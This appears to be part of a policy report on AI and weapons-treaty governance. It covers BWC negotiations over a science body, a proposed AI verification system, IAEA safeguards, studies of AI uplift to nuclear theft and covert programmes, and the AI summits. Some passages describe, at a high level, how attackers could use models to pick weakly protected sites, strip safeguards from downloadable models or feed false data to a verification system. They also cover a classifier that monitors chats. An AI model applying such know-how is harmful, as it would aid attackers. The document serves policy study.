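The United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, another automatic transcript, records a long argument among delegates on the second day of the August session over a single paragraph on reports. The United States proposed that the committee report to each annual meeting of the parties. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea supported this, and Panama and Singapore also wanted yearly reports. Russia, Cuba and Iran objected. Russia argued that Article XII of the treaty gives the job of considering new science to the review conference, which meets only about every five years.

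Britain replied that advice on emerging science loses much of its value if the advisers have to hold "five annual reports" for one conference. AI is probably the best example, since a report written in early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old, would not have reached a review conference until 2027.

Delegates settled this paragraph the next day. The Review Group will report annually to "states parties", and the review conference will receive a compilation covering five years. Meyer had suggested the term "states parties" during the debate because it avoids naming the annual meeting. Governments would therefore get the advice promptly, but the text does not specify whether they could act on it before the next review conference.

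That is part of a wider argument about the annual meeting's powers, an argument Meyer set aside at the start of the session as too difficult. Some governments want the meeting to oversee the new bodies and take decisions between review conferences. France, for example, insisted that the annual meeting should consider the recommendations of the parallel mechanism for cooperation. Others want only the review conference to have such powers. But review conferences sometimes fail, as in 2016, when the conference could not agree on a programme of work and left it to the next year's annual meeting, which did agree on one. If the annual meeting had no such power, a failed review conference could leave the science body without a topic or a committee for five years.

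Meyer also set aside the question of consensus. The parties already take decisions by consensus, but they disagree about how far to write this into the rules of the new bodies. Russia wanted the words "by consensus" in the paragraph on renewing the science body's mandate. If the review conference had to renew the mandate by consensus, any one government could end the body by refusing. The alternative is for the body to continue until the conference decides by consensus to close it, which would let any one government keep it open. In February delegates were still divided over which version to adopt.

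### Choosing the experts

The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) calls for an independent body that includes recognised experts and can bring in others as needed. Delegates say they want this too, but they also want governments to nominate the experts.

Regional balance is one difficulty. In 2025 Meyer looked for a precedent in the committee that helps run each review conference, whose members come from three regional groups left over from the Cold War. Russia has since declared itself a "Group of One" (CBW Events, 2025), and 25 seats are hard to divide among groups when one is a single country.

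In February 2026 delegates began to favour a different method, in which the chair of the science body would compile a list from governments' nominations and the review conference would approve it as a package. This would make it harder for governments to fight over individual names. However, somebody would have to appoint the chair before the conference had created the body. In the view of CBW Events, this would require a one-off arrangement.

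Niger wanted the rules to require "equitable geographical representation", since governments could meet a promise of "due reflection" just by trying to achieve it. Algeria, Cuba, Panama, South Africa and Thailand supported Niger's proposal, and Iran and China also wanted a reference to geography. Most of these countries also wanted the rules to mention gender balance or equal opportunity. The United States opposed mentioning either geography or gender and was the only delegation that refused to join a consensus. Delegates may have settled some of these disagreements by the end of the week, when they approved three paragraphs on the committee's membership.

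They also spent a good part of that Tuesday on whether experts should declare conflicts of interest. The question is especially relevant to AI because many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that make them. The OPCW's group on AI included an employee of Google DeepMind. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Arab Emirates and the United States all favoured some form of declaration. Canada's delegate, who has a scientific background, said that scientists routinely make such declarations and that nobody regards them as a punishment. The American delegate added that people with useful experience often have conflicts, and that governments should know about them when weighing the advice.

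Russia objected that governments could use groundless accusations to block experts they disliked, and Cuba thought other paragraphs already covered independence. Meyer kept asking what would happen to an expert who lied, and whether the blame would fall on the expert or the nominating country. India suggested making the declaration voluntary. Nobody had a good answer to Meyer's question, but Australia replied persuasively that an unenforceable rule may still encourage good practice. The matter was still unresolved when the day's session ended.

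Canada accepted in February that the parties' compulsory dues should pay for committee members to attend, but only if the experts turn out to be independent, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). It did not want to pay for what would amount to government representatives.

### The price of a science body

Delegates have linked the science body to a cooperation mechanism, which would help countries use biology for peaceful purposes under Article X. They have reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions mirror each other. When Meyer turned to staffing in February, one delegation would not discuss posts for the science body until it knew how many the cooperation mechanism would get. Its concern was reasonable, because one part of the October 2025 draft proposed three new posts for both mechanisms and other work, while another part gave three posts to the science body alone.

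Their funding would also be unequal, because compulsory dues would cover the science body's regular meetings while cooperation projects would depend on a fund of voluntary donations. India pointed out in August that compulsory dues were originally meant to finance the fund too, and that supporters had given this up to reach consensus. The United States then objected to donations from anyone who is not a party to the treaty, which would exclude the European Union. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. A poor country could reasonably fear being asked to approve a permanent science body in return for an empty fund.

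This stems from a decades-old argument over access to technology. Countries that export biological equipment want to decide for themselves whether a sale might help someone make a weapon. Countries that import it want to be able to challenge a refusal, and some also want the text to condemn "unilateral coercive measures", the diplomatic term for sanctions that one country or group imposes on another. CBW Events considers this probably the hardest subject in the negotiation.

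Both sides can find support in what earlier review conferences agreed. The October 2025 draft cites those conferences' statements that governments should not use the ban on helping others get weapons as a reason to restrict peaceful transfers and, in the next paragraph, their calls for effective export controls. In August, India and Norway led the search for a compromise, and delegates agreed on all but one sub-paragraph of a paragraph about restrictions that repeats such past understandings. A facilitator also proposed that governments use the cooperation mechanism's advisory group to discuss Article X and build trust, according to another United Nations transcript.

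AI could make this argument worse. In Article X, states promise the fullest possible exchange of "equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes. An AI model that designs proteins could plausibly count as such information. Anthropic already lets only users it has vetted use the unfiltered biological abilities of its most capable models. A public laboratory in a country under sanctions might not pass the vetting, and its government could call the refusal another denied export.

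The restriction could still be justified, because a company has no good way of checking what a distant laboratory will do with a model, and the treaty also obliges governments not to help anyone make biological weapons. But a science body that recommended tighter limits on access to AI models, without saying how poorer countries could still use them, would probably lose the consensus it needs. The cooperation mechanism might help by paying for supervised access or training. Under the 2025 draft, its steering group would work with the science body to identify discoveries that countries could share, which would be a natural place to start.

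### Why 93.5% may not be enough

The 93.5% figure measures how much of the text is agreed, not how important those parts are, so the document may be further from finished than it sounds. The figure also includes yellow passages on which some delegations have already changed their minds. The remaining text includes the issues that Meyer set aside because they were the hardest. In February, when the figure was 75%, he warned that the rest "may be the most difficult parts".

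The green text is also provisional. Delegates agree to each paragraph *ad referendum*, on the assumption that they will later agree to the whole document. If they do not, no delegation is bound by the paragraphs it has accepted. The Working Group needs consensus for its final report, so one government could block all of it over a single sentence on sanctions.

Governments disagreed over endorsing the voluntary Tianjin guidelines on codes of conduct for scientists, which are named after a Chinese city and strongly supported by China. The October 2025 draft would have had governments "welcome" the guidelines. In August the United States proposed deleting the sentence, Iran wanted to "take note" of the guidelines, and China said it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

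CBW Events attributes the delays to a few delegations. In its August reports, it names Iran and Russia as the two that had objected in recent sessions, although by then the United States was also holding up text. Most delegates seem ready to accept the package even though they dislike parts of it. Inexperience is another problem. Specialists taught diplomats how scientific advice works before the 2022 review conference, but only a handful of those diplomats were still attending the talks by February 2026.

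Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned delegates on his last working day in Geneva that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". He was still optimistic, and CBW Events points out that negotiators often make their final compromises just before time runs out. The August session benefited from small rooms one floor below the main hall, where groups could work on separate issues. The December session will be in the Tempus Building, a temporary structure that CBW Events considers less suited to such group work.

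Some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether, if the talks fail, scientific advice could be organised under the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody could insist on a matching cooperation mechanism. For the same reason, many developing countries would have little cause to support the idea.

### An AI system that everyone can trust

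Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and that he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. The offer was surprising because the United States had rejected the draft verification protocol in 2001 and had been wary of verification ever since. Trump did not explain what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen if it found something suspicious.

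Such a system could help by translating the annual forms that governments already submit, comparing them with earlier years' forms and checking them against scientific papers, patents, trade records and satellite images. If a country declared one high-security laboratory but its scientists published work that they could only have done in another one, a person might take weeks to notice. An AI system could look for similar gaps in every country's forms within a day.

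The forms are a weak basis for the system because, even in the best year, only about 60% of the parties submitted one. The system would also generate more questions about a country that publishes a great deal than about one that publishes nothing, so it could penalise openness. A government with a secret programme would know which sources the software used and could keep its work out of them or add false information.

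The greater difficulty is that the treaty bans activities according to their purpose. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and research on a dangerous virus can serve defence or attack. An AI system could find the fermenter but would seldom find much evidence of how its owner intended to use it.

A typical discovery would prove little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that a country has a secret weapons programme. The system finds an undeclared fermentation plant, and such plants are twice as common in countries with a weapons programme as in those without. The odds become 2 to 19, so the chance rises to 2 ÷ 21, or about 9.5%. That may justify asking the country a question, but not accusing it. A discovery ten times as common in countries with a programme would instead raise the chance to 10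 ÷ 29, or about 34%. Evidence that strong usually comes from documents, witnesses or samples collected on site.

The BWC gives nobody the right to visit a site and collect information. A warning system would be much more valuable if its warnings led to visits, but governments would have to negotiate those visits, which they failed to do in the 1990s.

The hardest part of the promise may be building a system that "everyone can trust". Russia has spent years accusing the United States of running illegal biological laboratories and is unlikely to accept findings from an American model. Other governments would want to know who had trained the system, on which data, and whether it treated American laboratories the same as Iranian ones. Because a score with no explanation would be useless as evidence, they could reasonably ask that the system show the documents behind each warning, so that experts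 from several countries could check them.

### What happened to the proposal

Meyer's draft of 1 October 2025 appeared eight days after the speech. It does not mention an AI system, but it proposes a new working group on compliance and verification, open to all parties. The group's tasks would include studying scientific developments that might make new verification measures possible, and AI would easily fit within that task. But the group would normally report to the review conference after next, in 2032.

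CBW Events' daily reports on the February and August 2026 sessions describe no American paper on the system and no direct response to it from another government. Delegates may have discussed it in the small groups, which met in private, but a serious attempt to win support for the idea would probably have come up in the public meetings too.

The reports do show how governments responded to other American positions on verification. In February the United States wanted the new working group to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require countries to destroy any they have. Many delegations resisted. Some pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions, such as the ban on helping another country get the weapons. Others wanted verification to cover the promise of cooperation in Article X. If this second group got its way, a system that searched trade records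 for suspicious purchases might also have to count the export licences that rich countries had refused, which Trump presumably did not intend.

The United States was also uneasy about the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", although the parties had accepted it in 2022 because the word "possible" commits nobody. Some delegations maintain that verification must be legally binding to work. India wanted any arrangement to apply to all parties without discrimination. An AI system that one country offered to run on a voluntary basis would have trouble meeting either demand.

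On 17 August the United States, whose president had promised to enforce the treaty, asked to keep part of the verification paragraph yellow because it had concerns. The next day Russia refused to turn several paragraphs about the science body green until the verification paragraph was green too. By the end of the week a Dutch diplomat had found wording from Article I that let delegates agree on almost all the remaining points about what the verification group would discuss.

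The United States could show what it meant without waiting for 2032. The October 2025 draft encourages governments to run voluntary trials of verification measures with industry and report the results to the new working group. American officials could run their system on US forms and laboratories, invite foreign experts to watch, and publish the system's mistakes. This would give other governments something specific to accept or reject, though it would not settle whether AI can detect a secret weapons programme.

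## 2020–2026: AI at the nuclear agency and in nuclear treaty reviews

Trump offered AI verification to a treaty that has no inspectors, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does have them, and its analysts already use AI to work through their evidence. AI also comes up at the agency because data centres need so much electricity that their owners have become interested in reactors, and because a government or criminal group might use AI to help it get a nuclear weapon. These subjects have little in common, so the agency could become very good at using AI for inspections and still know almost nothing about how much AI helps people who want a nuclear weapon.

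### Sorting pictures and documents

Safeguards analysts compare a government's declarations with evidence from cameras inside nuclear plants, satellite images, scientific papers and other public material. A camera in a fuel store that took a picture every five minutes would produce about 105,000 a year, nearly all of a room where nothing is happening. A program trained to recognize how the room normally looks might pick out 1,000 of them for an analyst, who would look for signs such as a container that moved on a day when the plant reported no movements.

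The program's more serious mistake would be to discard a picture that matters, because probably nobody would look at it again. Flagging a harmless shadow takes only a minute of an analyst's time. The agency could ask people to check a random 1,000 of the 104,000 discarded pictures, which would soon reveal a program that was often wrong. But the sample would have only about a 1% chance of including any particular picture. This is a good reason to keep the seals, the material accounts and the visits, since a thief or a dishonest government would have to get past those too.

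Language models can do similar work on documents, but they sometimes invent things. The agency discussed this problem at a workshop in Vienna from 27 to 29 January 2025, where 30 outside experts advised its safeguards staff. According to the IAEA's summary of the workshop, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), such inventions are "currently an inevitable feature" of these models. A partial remedy is to have the program first search a collection of real documents and cite the ones it used, so that an analyst can check its answer against them. The program may still misread a document or fail to find the right one.

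People may also fabricate evidence. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, warns of AI-generated false information and manipulated satellite images. A government could use them to hide a building, or to make a rival appear to have one. Analysts can buy a second image from another satellite company, but they will do so only if they suspect the first one.

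An IAEA finding based on an invented paper or a doctored image would do lasting damage, because any accused government could use a proven fabrication to dismiss the agency's sound findings as well. Governments would closely examine accusations such as the agency's 2025 conclusion that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material. The workshop's summary therefore states that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions.

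The rest of the workshop's advice was similarly cautious. The experts suggested that the agency start with small projects, prefer simple and transparent programs where they work well enough, and build its own test for software that analyzes satellite images. They also thought AI could help spot unexpected movements of nuclear material and predict when a surveillance camera is about to fail. The summary's statement that AI "does not reason but generates patterns from data" was already debatable in January 2025 and is harder to defend now, but the advice to have people check the results does not depend on it.

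This approach works because the IAEA can follow up. An analyst who notices an odd building can compare it with the state's declarations. The agency can also question the government and, especially where an additional protocol is in force, ask to visit.

### Reactors for data centres

The IAEA's statute requires it to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and to guard against military use. In December 2025 it held a symposium in Vienna on AI and nuclear energy, which covered reactors as a power source for data centres and AI as a tool for the nuclear industry, subjects that have little to do with uplift.

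Google's and Microsoft's reactor deals bear on nuclear security, the protection of nuclear material and sites against criminals. Anita Nilsson, who ran the IAEA's nuclear security office from 2002 to 2011, cites the deals in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* (2025) and asks whether existing law is adequate as nuclear energy expands. Fresh fuel for ordinary power reactors is not enriched enough for a bomb, so more reactors would mainly mean more potential sabotage targets and more work for inspectors.

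AI could help guard nuclear facilities, for example by recognising faces at the gate. Nilsson notes that an intruder could also use it to produce false images or personal data to get in. She is less worried about drones and other unmanned vehicles, because they would have to pass several checkpoints to reach the most sensitive part of a plant.

### What the agency has said about misuse

The summary of the January 2025 workshop contains only a few lines on misuse. Its introduction says that AI may "change the proliferation landscape" and that the safeguards department has to keep up with anything that could undermine its work. One finding warns that people may use AI in producing nuclear material, including in enrichment and reprocessing, the stages that can yield material for a bomb. The summary says that preventing this will require policymakers and industry to work together, but proposes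 nothing specific. It does not estimate how much AI could help a proliferator or describe any test of this.

The agency's nuclear security staff handle the threat from criminals, but they can only help and advise governments. They can address AI mainly through the threat assessment, in which a government describes the attackers its plants must be able to withstand. If AI makes attackers better informed, that description has to change. The agency can explain how, but each government decides whether to follow the advice.

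### Good advice and no material

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Case Lackner and Kara (2025) argue that a group without state backing probably could not build a modern nuclear weapon. They think such a group might be able to build a crude device using public information, which leaves less for an AI model to add. The main obstacle is getting the nuclear material, most of which is kept in heavily guarded buildings.

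Some invented figures show how strongly this limits uplift. Suppose a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting enough material, and a 20% chance of making a working device if it does. Its overall chance is 1 in 50,000. Even an AI model that made the group's technical work perfect would raise this only to 1 in 10,000, because the group would still have to get the material.

The same arithmetic applies in biology, but the limit is much looser because organisms multiply. More of the difficulty comes from the skill required, which a model's advice might help with.

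But the argument holds only if AI affects just the technical work. If AI also helped a group steal material, it would raise the limit itself. A government, unlike such a group, can also make its own material.

### Could AI help someone get past the guards?

Sarah Case Lackner, a former IAEA nuclear security officer, and Zaheed Kara, an AI safety researcher, studied the possibility of theft, and of sabotage that would release dangerous amounts of radiation. They wrote the study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research and training institute, with money from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body.

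The VCDNP and the Forum brought together people from AI companies and specialists in nuclear security, two groups that previously had little contact. They met online in July and October 2025, and the VCDNP also held a series of consultations with experts from both fields. The organisers asked which abilities of frontier models would most help an attacker, how assessing nuclear risks differs from assessing risks to other infrastructure, and who could do what about the nuclear risks. They did not cover weaknesses in the AI systems that nuclear plants use.

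Case Lackner and Kara divide an attack into target selection, attack planning and skill building, and execution. The experts generally expected AI to help most before the attack began. Their main concern was that a model could quickly combine huge amounts of public information about nuclear sites and draw useful conclusions from it. Regulators and courts publish a great deal of this information, and until now its volume and technical difficulty have given some protection. A model might make a less capable attacker better at choosing a weakly protected site.

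They expected AI to help less with carrying out an attack, because at the highest-risk sites an attacker would probably have to get inside to complete it. They also thought AI would make familiar kinds of attack more likely to succeed, rather than create new ones. Some experts pointed out that older software can also sift large amounts of data, so it is unclear how much the newest models add.

In their study, Case Lackner and Kara set out where specialists would expect to find uplift. They do not claim to have measured any, and nobody in the project tested for it. A safe test seems possible. Researchers could write documents about an imaginary plant, give them to people with and without AI, and have security staff grade the results in private.

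Case Lackner and Kara conclude that AI developers and nuclear specialists have to assess the risks together, because each group would otherwise misjudge the other's field. The two groups will also have to share the work of reducing the risks, but the researchers expect it to fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear side. Developers can train their models not to reconstruct secret information about a site, but they cannot foresee every kind of plant, and many plants keep their arrangements secret. An attacker can also remove the safeguards from a publicly downloadable model.

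A fence protects a nuclear plant equally well whichever AI model an intruder consulted, and the plant's operator can repair a weak point without knowing who might have found it. Defenders against biological weapons have no comparable set of buildings to guard.

Operators and regulators may want to publish less about their sites, and the study suggests that governments reconsider the balance between security and openness. But people who live near a reactor have good reasons to read its environmental assessment, and withdrawing a document doesn't remove the copies already in circulation.

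Case Lackner and Kara recommend regular, off-the-record meetings between the two communities, and suggest that civil society organisations run them. That would probably be quicker than asking the IAEA's 180 members to agree on a format, but the agency would depend on what participants chose to pass on. They also recommend security measures covering computer systems, suppliers and attempts to deceive or recruit staff, which governments would keep revising as models improve.

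### Tests in the United States

The most direct public-sector work on AI models and nuclear weapons has taken place outside the IAEA. In 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, began to assess Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the NNSA and American national laboratories on a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. Anthropic reported that the classifier was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests, and began using it to monitor conversations with Claude.

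The NNSA was an obvious partner because its staff are allowed to know whether an answer about bomb design is correct, while an AI company's employees normally are not. The company also needed help distinguishing dangerous questions from students' questions about reactors or nuclear medicine, since a crude filter would block both.

The 96% figure measures how well the program sorts conversations, not how much Claude could help someone if the program were not in place. A good public estimate of that is unlikely because nuclear weapons design is secret. Delegates in Vienna therefore have even less evidence than those in Geneva, who can at least read about a laboratory study of 153 novices.

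The IAEA would find it hard to repeat the work. Its staff come from many countries, most of which have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the NPT forbids the nuclear-weapon states from helping them do so. A mixed team that learned enough to grade a model's answers on bomb design would itself be a proliferation problem. The agency could more easily test what models know about hiding nuclear material from inspectors, a subject on which its staff are experts.

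### Hiding a programme from inspectors

Scarce material is much less of an obstacle to a government. Iraq, North Korea and Iran all ran secret nuclear programmes while parties to the NPT, and the agency's inspectors largely missed Iraq's until 1991. Producing the material in secret is hard mainly because enrichment and reprocessing usually need large plants or leave traces, whereas a weapon's final assembly can take place in a small laboratory.

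In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) argue that AI could make secret production easier. Language models might supply expertise that a country lacks and, together with 3D printing, might let it make parts it would otherwise have to buy from monitored suppliers. Companies will keep improving the models for ordinary commercial reasons, but inspection methods have tended to improve in steps after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme.

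Allison and Herzog turn this into a mathematical model. They give the ability to hide a programme a score of 20 in 2025 and the ability to detect one a score of 50. The hiding score grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, while the detection score rises in steps. The chance of detection depends on the gap between them, meaning the hiding score minus the detection score:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

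The chance is about 98% when detection leads by 10 points and about 12% when hiding leads by 10 points. Allison and Herzog assume that each of about ten technically advanced countries has a 0.5% annual chance of trying to build a bomb in secret. That works out to an average of one attempt every 20 years, which roughly matches the record since 1991.

They ran the model with technology for hiding a programme doubling every 36, 25 or 7 months until it nears the ceiling. They also compared ordinary improvements in detection with large early investments in it. In some runs, governments became up to four times as likely to attempt a programme when hiding was far ahead of detection. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years.

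| Doubling time | Ordinary detection | Large early investment | Ordinary detection, more governments tempted | Large early investment, more governments tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | about 0 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

At a constant rate of 0.05 attempts a year, there would be 0.5 attempts per decade, of which about a third would go undetected in the slowest case (0.17 ÷ 0.5) and 80% in the fastest (0.40 ÷ 0.5). Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection is an excellent investment if AI advances slowly, but if it advances very fast, governments will also have to restrict the technology or reduce countries' reasons for wanting a bomb.

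These results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The large investments raise the detection score from 50 to 82, but the hiding score can reach 120, so detection is certain to fall behind in the fastest case. In the slowest case, detection stays ahead for the decade that the table covers, but under the same formula the hiding score passes 82 after about 10.3 years. A different ceiling or a longer period could therefore change the advice.

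Allison and Herzog describe the model as a way of organising the argument and not as a forecast, which is fair. Its weakest assumption is probably the doubling time of 7 months, which comes from measurements of how fast AI has been improving. Enrichment plants do not shrink as fast as AI gets better at writing software, because factories, power supplies and metal parts change slowly. They allow for this with the ceiling on the hiding score, but in their fastest case the score gets close to it in about three years.

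Allison and Herzog also discuss a more optimistic view from the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who has argued that governments may struggle to fit new technologies into a nuclear programme, as many have before. They reply that AI is different because it is general-purpose and already widespread, so most countries will have people who know how to use it. This is a good answer for office work and design, but nobody has publicly shown that AI lets a country produce bomb material where inspectors would miss it. Until someone does, the older evidence that secret plants are difficult to build and hide deserves more weight.

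Inspectors will have better tools as well. Allison and Herzog mention software that searches satellite images, trade records and video from plants, but they worry that an agency may take years to approve a promising program. The IAEA has advised itself to start small and check everything, which is the right way to avoid false accusations but will also make the agency slower than a government with something to hide.

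### The 2026 review conference

The parties to the NPT could discuss all this when they met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026. AI had come up at their preparatory meetings, most often as a danger in the command and control of existing nuclear weapons. A working paper for the 2025 meeting, posted by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, grouped AI with cyber capabilities and space technology and cited a call at the 2022 conference for more dialogue about such technologies. *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process* (Alvira, 2025) described the discussions as "vague and overarching".

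The first draft by the 2026 conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called for human control over nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*, many states supported this, and several wanted the text to go further on AI. A later version, Rev. 2, still called for human control at all times and for steps to reduce the risks from AI.

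Viet circulated Rev. 3 on 21 May, with 45 operative paragraphs instead of 93. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *One Day To Go* that the passages on human control and AI had disappeared. Rev. 3 instead mentioned "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" in a list of ways to reduce nuclear risks. An opinion article by InDepthNews (2026) claims that Russia alone had opposed the earlier language. Elbahtimy refers only to states reluctant to accept limits on military AI, without naming any.

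The general phrase survived into the fourth revision, but Viet never put that text forward for adoption, mainly because of a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence and Iran refused to accept it (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026).

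The conference therefore adopted no position on AI and proliferation, and even the drafts contained little on the subject. Delegates fought over wording about governments that already have nuclear weapons, and the phrase that survived, "emerging technologies", appeared among measures to prevent miscalculation between those governments. The phrase could be read to include a model that helps someone enrich uranium, but nothing in the published accounts of the negotiations suggests that anyone intended that reading. In October, the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) judged that the conference had failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

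The parties' focus on AI in nuclear command systems is understandable. Most of them have no nuclear weapons and use these conferences to press the five recognised nuclear powers to disarm, and they can ask those five to give up AI in their command systems. Uplift is harder to address because it concerns countries and groups that might want a bomb, and the delegates could not agree on a single sentence about the most obvious candidate.

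The next review conference is due in 2031. To get a more useful discussion before then, Alvira suggests starting with less contentious technical subjects, such as the benefits of AI for IAEA safeguards. Many governments would find that easy to support, and it would give the agency's staff a reason to brief delegates on what AI can and cannot do. But safeguards are less neutral than the proposal implies, because a government that the IAEA has accused of hiding nuclear material has little reason to welcome software that is better at finding it.

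## 2023–2026: how AI summits and AI safety bodies treat the same risks

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries agreed that an AI model could pose a severe risk if it helped terrorists or other groups without state backing to get chemical or biological weapons. The latest review conferences of the three weapons treaties, in 2022, 2023 and 2026, agreed on nothing comparable. Britain began the series of AI summits in 2023, and governments have since created institutes that test AI models, a regular scientific report, European rules for developers and a United Nations panel. People in these bodies generally know far more about AI models than treaty delegates do. But only the European rules are binding, and the summits soon stopped mentioning weapons.

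### From biotechnology to weapons

Representatives of 28 countries, including China, India and the United States, met at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) places the main dangers at the "frontier" of AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the best of the time. It also covers specialised AI that could cause comparable harm, which would include a powerful biological design tool.

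The governments that agreed to the declaration were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology but did not mention weapons. "Biotechnology" could refer to a terrorist's pathogen or a laboratory accident, and this vagueness probably made it easier for so many of them to agree. The declaration also refers five times to working in or with existing international forums, without naming any. A delegate who wanted to raise AI under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) could have quoted any of these passages.

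The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) was far more specific. Ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it were able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. They wanted evaluators to judge that ability without any company safeguards, because safeguards can fail.

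The statement also affirms the importance of acting consistently with the BWC, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and Security Council Resolution 1540, "in accordance with each state's obligations". At least one signatory of the statement, Israel, needed that qualification because it has ratified neither convention.

The ministers did not mention nuclear weapons or governments that might use AI in their own weapons programmes. A month later, the specialists on the chemical weapons panel in Berlin thought that states in particular might see an advantage in using AI this way. China, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign in Seoul.

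### The missing threshold

The 27 countries also planned to identify the level at which a model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. The UK Government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented AI help with biological and chemical weapons as one of the main subjects of this work.

Sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, made a parallel promise by signing voluntary commitments on the summit's first day. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that they agreed to define unacceptable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a system if they could not reduce its risks enough. Each was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, according to the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments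 AI Seoul Summit*.

Companies have done much more than governments to define when an AI model is too dangerous. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic use theirs to rate their models. Governments have never agreed on a common threshold, so each company still sets its own.

Part of the difficulty is that "meaningfully assist" needs a number before anyone can apply it. Suppose governments had decided that a model crosses the line if it doubles a novice's chance of success. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 6.6% of novices without AI completed the core tasks, so researchers would be looking for a rise to 13.2%. If they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling, a standard formula gives the number of people they need in each group:

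(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 317

That is more than 600 people, about four times as many as took part in the eight-week trial. Somebody would have to repeat the exercise for each important new model. A threshold based on written tests would be much cheaper to apply, but novices with AI have done four times better on such tests while gaining little in the laboratory.

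### More signatures and less about weapons

The Paris summit in February 2025 produced no common thresholds. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, reported that discussion of AI's risks was sidelined there. More than 50 countries, including India and China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that had no passage on weapons. The United States and Britain did not sign it. Krishnamurthy's account fits this outcome better than The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), which groups Paris with Bletchley and Seoul as summits that put significant emphasis on frontier risks.

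A year later, 87 countries, the European Union and a UN fund for agriculture endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. This time the endorsers included the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran. The declaration does not mention weapons or frontier models. Its short passage on security welcomes "industry-led voluntary measures" and notes that a better understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

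The hosts of the Bletchley and New Delhi summits had different interests. Britain had called a summit about safety, while India wanted to discuss access to AI and economic development, which matter more to most of the countries it invited. The size of the groups may also have made a difference. The number of signatories fits that explanation, and the BWC talks make it easy to believe that Iran, Russia and the United States would struggle to agree on language about biological weapons, but China did sign the Bletchley text. Nothing in the New Delhi declaration suggests that governments had reassessed the risk of weapons and found it smaller.

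Governments were most explicit about weapons in 2024, when the published studies had found that AI gave little or no added help to people trying to make them. They were less explicit when they met in New Delhi in 2026, although by then several companies had released models with extra precautions because they could not rule out such help.

### The scientific report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which the governments at Bletchley had asked for, continues the weapons discussion with seven pages on biological and chemical risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the work, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The 29 countries listed include China but not the United States or Russia, although many contributors work at American institutions. The report does not recommend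 policies.

The most useful pages for a treaty delegate may be those on specialised biological tools, which company ratings mostly do not cover. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% (about 14% of all the best-performing tools, by multiplication) were fully open source, so anyone could copy them. Another study found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

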